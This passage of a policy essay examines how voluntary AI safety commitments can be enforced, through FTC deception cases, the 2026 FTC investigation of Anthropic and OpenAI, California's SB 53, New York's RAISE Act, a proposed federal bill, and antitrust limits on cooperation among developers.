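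The theory also does not easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for laws. Amodei wants Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and to let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model. He argues that only a law can make every company comply, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In the five-developer example, this seems reasonable even for selfish firms, because each gains 1.5 if a law makes all of them do A and nothing if none of them does.

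David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has a less flattering explanation. He says big companies want rules that they can afford and startups cannot. Both explanations could be true of the same proposal. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether those who proposed it would accept a version that exempted small developers, but such an exemption has its own drawback, as the state laws show.

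### Can the FTC punish a broken promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

The agency has long applied this to broken privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The settlement included no fine but required Facebook to stop misleading users and accept regular outside audits. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC can therefore turn a promise into a binding order, but a company usually pays heavily only when it breaks the promise again. In 2021 the Supreme Court also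 made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money.

A false claim that a company had tested a model for dangerous abilities would fit this pattern well, but many voluntary provisions would not. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise of "robust" controls, or that a customer had chosen a chatbot because its developer signed an agreement in Seoul. A company that publicly withdraws a pledge before breaking it is even less likely to face FTC action. The FTC's power may even encourage companies to promise less.

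News of a broad FTC investigation into the safety of AI systems emerged on 30 September 2026 (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The subpoenas covered marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, which would let officials compare what the companies did with what they told customers.

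On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. The FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI by 4 November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). But Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. An investigation can therefore impose some of a penalty's costs before anyone has proved a breach.

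States can bring similar cases. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case concerns claims about a product, not a breach of a joint agreement.

The federal government has also acted against companies more informally. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after private negotiations. Such pressure is fast and can be very costly to a company, but it enforces agreements poorly because companies cannot predict which conduct will provoke it.

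### Promises that states have made compulsory

State laws are more predictable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made several voluntary provisions mandatory for large developers of frontier models.

| Voluntary provision | Duty in California |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one and follow it |
| Report publicly on models | Publish a report with each new frontier model |
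| Share safety information | Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |
| Protect model weights | Describe in the framework how the company does so |
| Arrange outside testing | Describe in the framework how the company uses outside assessors |
| Hold back a model that is too risky | None, unless the company's own framework promises it |

The duty to follow the framework matters most for selective adoption. A company that published thresholds after Seoul and then ignored them risked only criticism, but in California it now risks a fine. It still writes the framework itself, so it can leave out a costly measure at the start instead of skipping it later. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for these companies, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that meets the $500 million revenue threshold for being "large".

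New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Both states' laws apply whether or not a company has signed a voluntary agreement. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, but they have the same duties as its signatories if they train models large enough to be covered.

Lawfare notes that both laws use the $500 million revenue threshold to spare smaller companies, although startups dispute that it does. If two developers release equally dangerous models, and one has sales of $2 billion while the other has sales of $100 million and generous investors, California requires only the first to publish a framework and follow it. A customer that the first turns away may then find the second less careful. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it excludes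 a developer that achieves the same abilities with less computing power. Sacks complains that fixed compliance costs would crush the makers of small custom models. Safety advocates reply, according to Axios, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download and alter them.

Congress could extend these duties to the whole country. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two representatives introduced in July, would cover developers above the same computing threshold. The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would preserve stronger state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly opposes any federal override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals. The bill's Republican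 sponsor had not accepted Trahan's changes by the end of November, and President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### What competition law allows

Without a law, developers might try to punish free-riders themselves, but competition law limits such penalties, as the chemical association found. An industry body can do more if the government backs it. Demis Hassabis has proposed one for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. A federal agency supervises FINRA, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, so they can't escape its rules by resigning and staying in business.

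Agreeing to limit AI development is a larger legal problem for companies than agreeing to test together. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a promise among rivals to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict output. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

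Sharing warnings carries much less legal risk. A federal policy statement from 2014 says that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for reports of flaws and incidents, but not for agreements about release dates or the pace of development. The provisions that are easiest to carry out together are therefore also the easiest to defend in court. An agreement to pause would be the hardest to defend, although pausing is the step companies most fear taking alone.

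Competition law can also penalize agreements that weaken safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and agreed not to do better than the law required, as Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* recounts. AI developers that agreed on a weak testing standard might be in a similar position. A blanket exemption from competition law for "safety cooperation" could protect such agreements along with the useful ones.

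In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI said that it needed no waiver for its own safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

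*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, proposed a limited antitrust exemption and sought to put it in the annual defence bill. The exemption would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays Bloomberg. As described, it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

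Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. New guidance would reassure companies about what federal officials will do, but private plaintiffs could still sue them. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with rivals.

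### The case against compulsion

Laws may lock in the wrong rules. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may seem sensible one year but miss dangerous models the next, and Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. One of the Chamber's experts opposed a statutory exemption partly because officials can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than a law. The same objection applies to detailed testing rules. Legislators can reduce the problem by writing the duty into law and letting an agency update the tests, but companies would then have to trust the agency.

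Sacks predicts that a regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The objection about queues is fair for a system in which officials must approve every model, but much weaker for SB 53, which requires companies to publish and report but not to wait for permission.

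The loss of candour is harder to avoid. Nuclear operators let INPO's teams see their failings partly because the results stay private. If every criticism could lead to a fine, a plant manager would have a reason to hide problems and an inspector might hesitate to write them down. But secrecy also means the public has to take the industry's word that it is improving. In 1990, two members of Congress asked its auditors to review how the NRC used INPO's evaluations (GAO, 1991). The members saw the evaluations as a possible supplement to the regulator's own work.

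AI developers may soon face the same choice. The FTC's investigation also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse safety incidents, and Curi reported that the agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. If a company expects its evaluator's notes to end up in a lawsuit, it may give the evaluator less access or ask for a vaguer report. A law could protect these notes while requiring the auditor to tell the regulator about any serious danger the company had failed to fix. Companies would still have some reason to hide such a danger from the auditor, so the law would also need to punish misleading the auditor more heavily than the problem itself.
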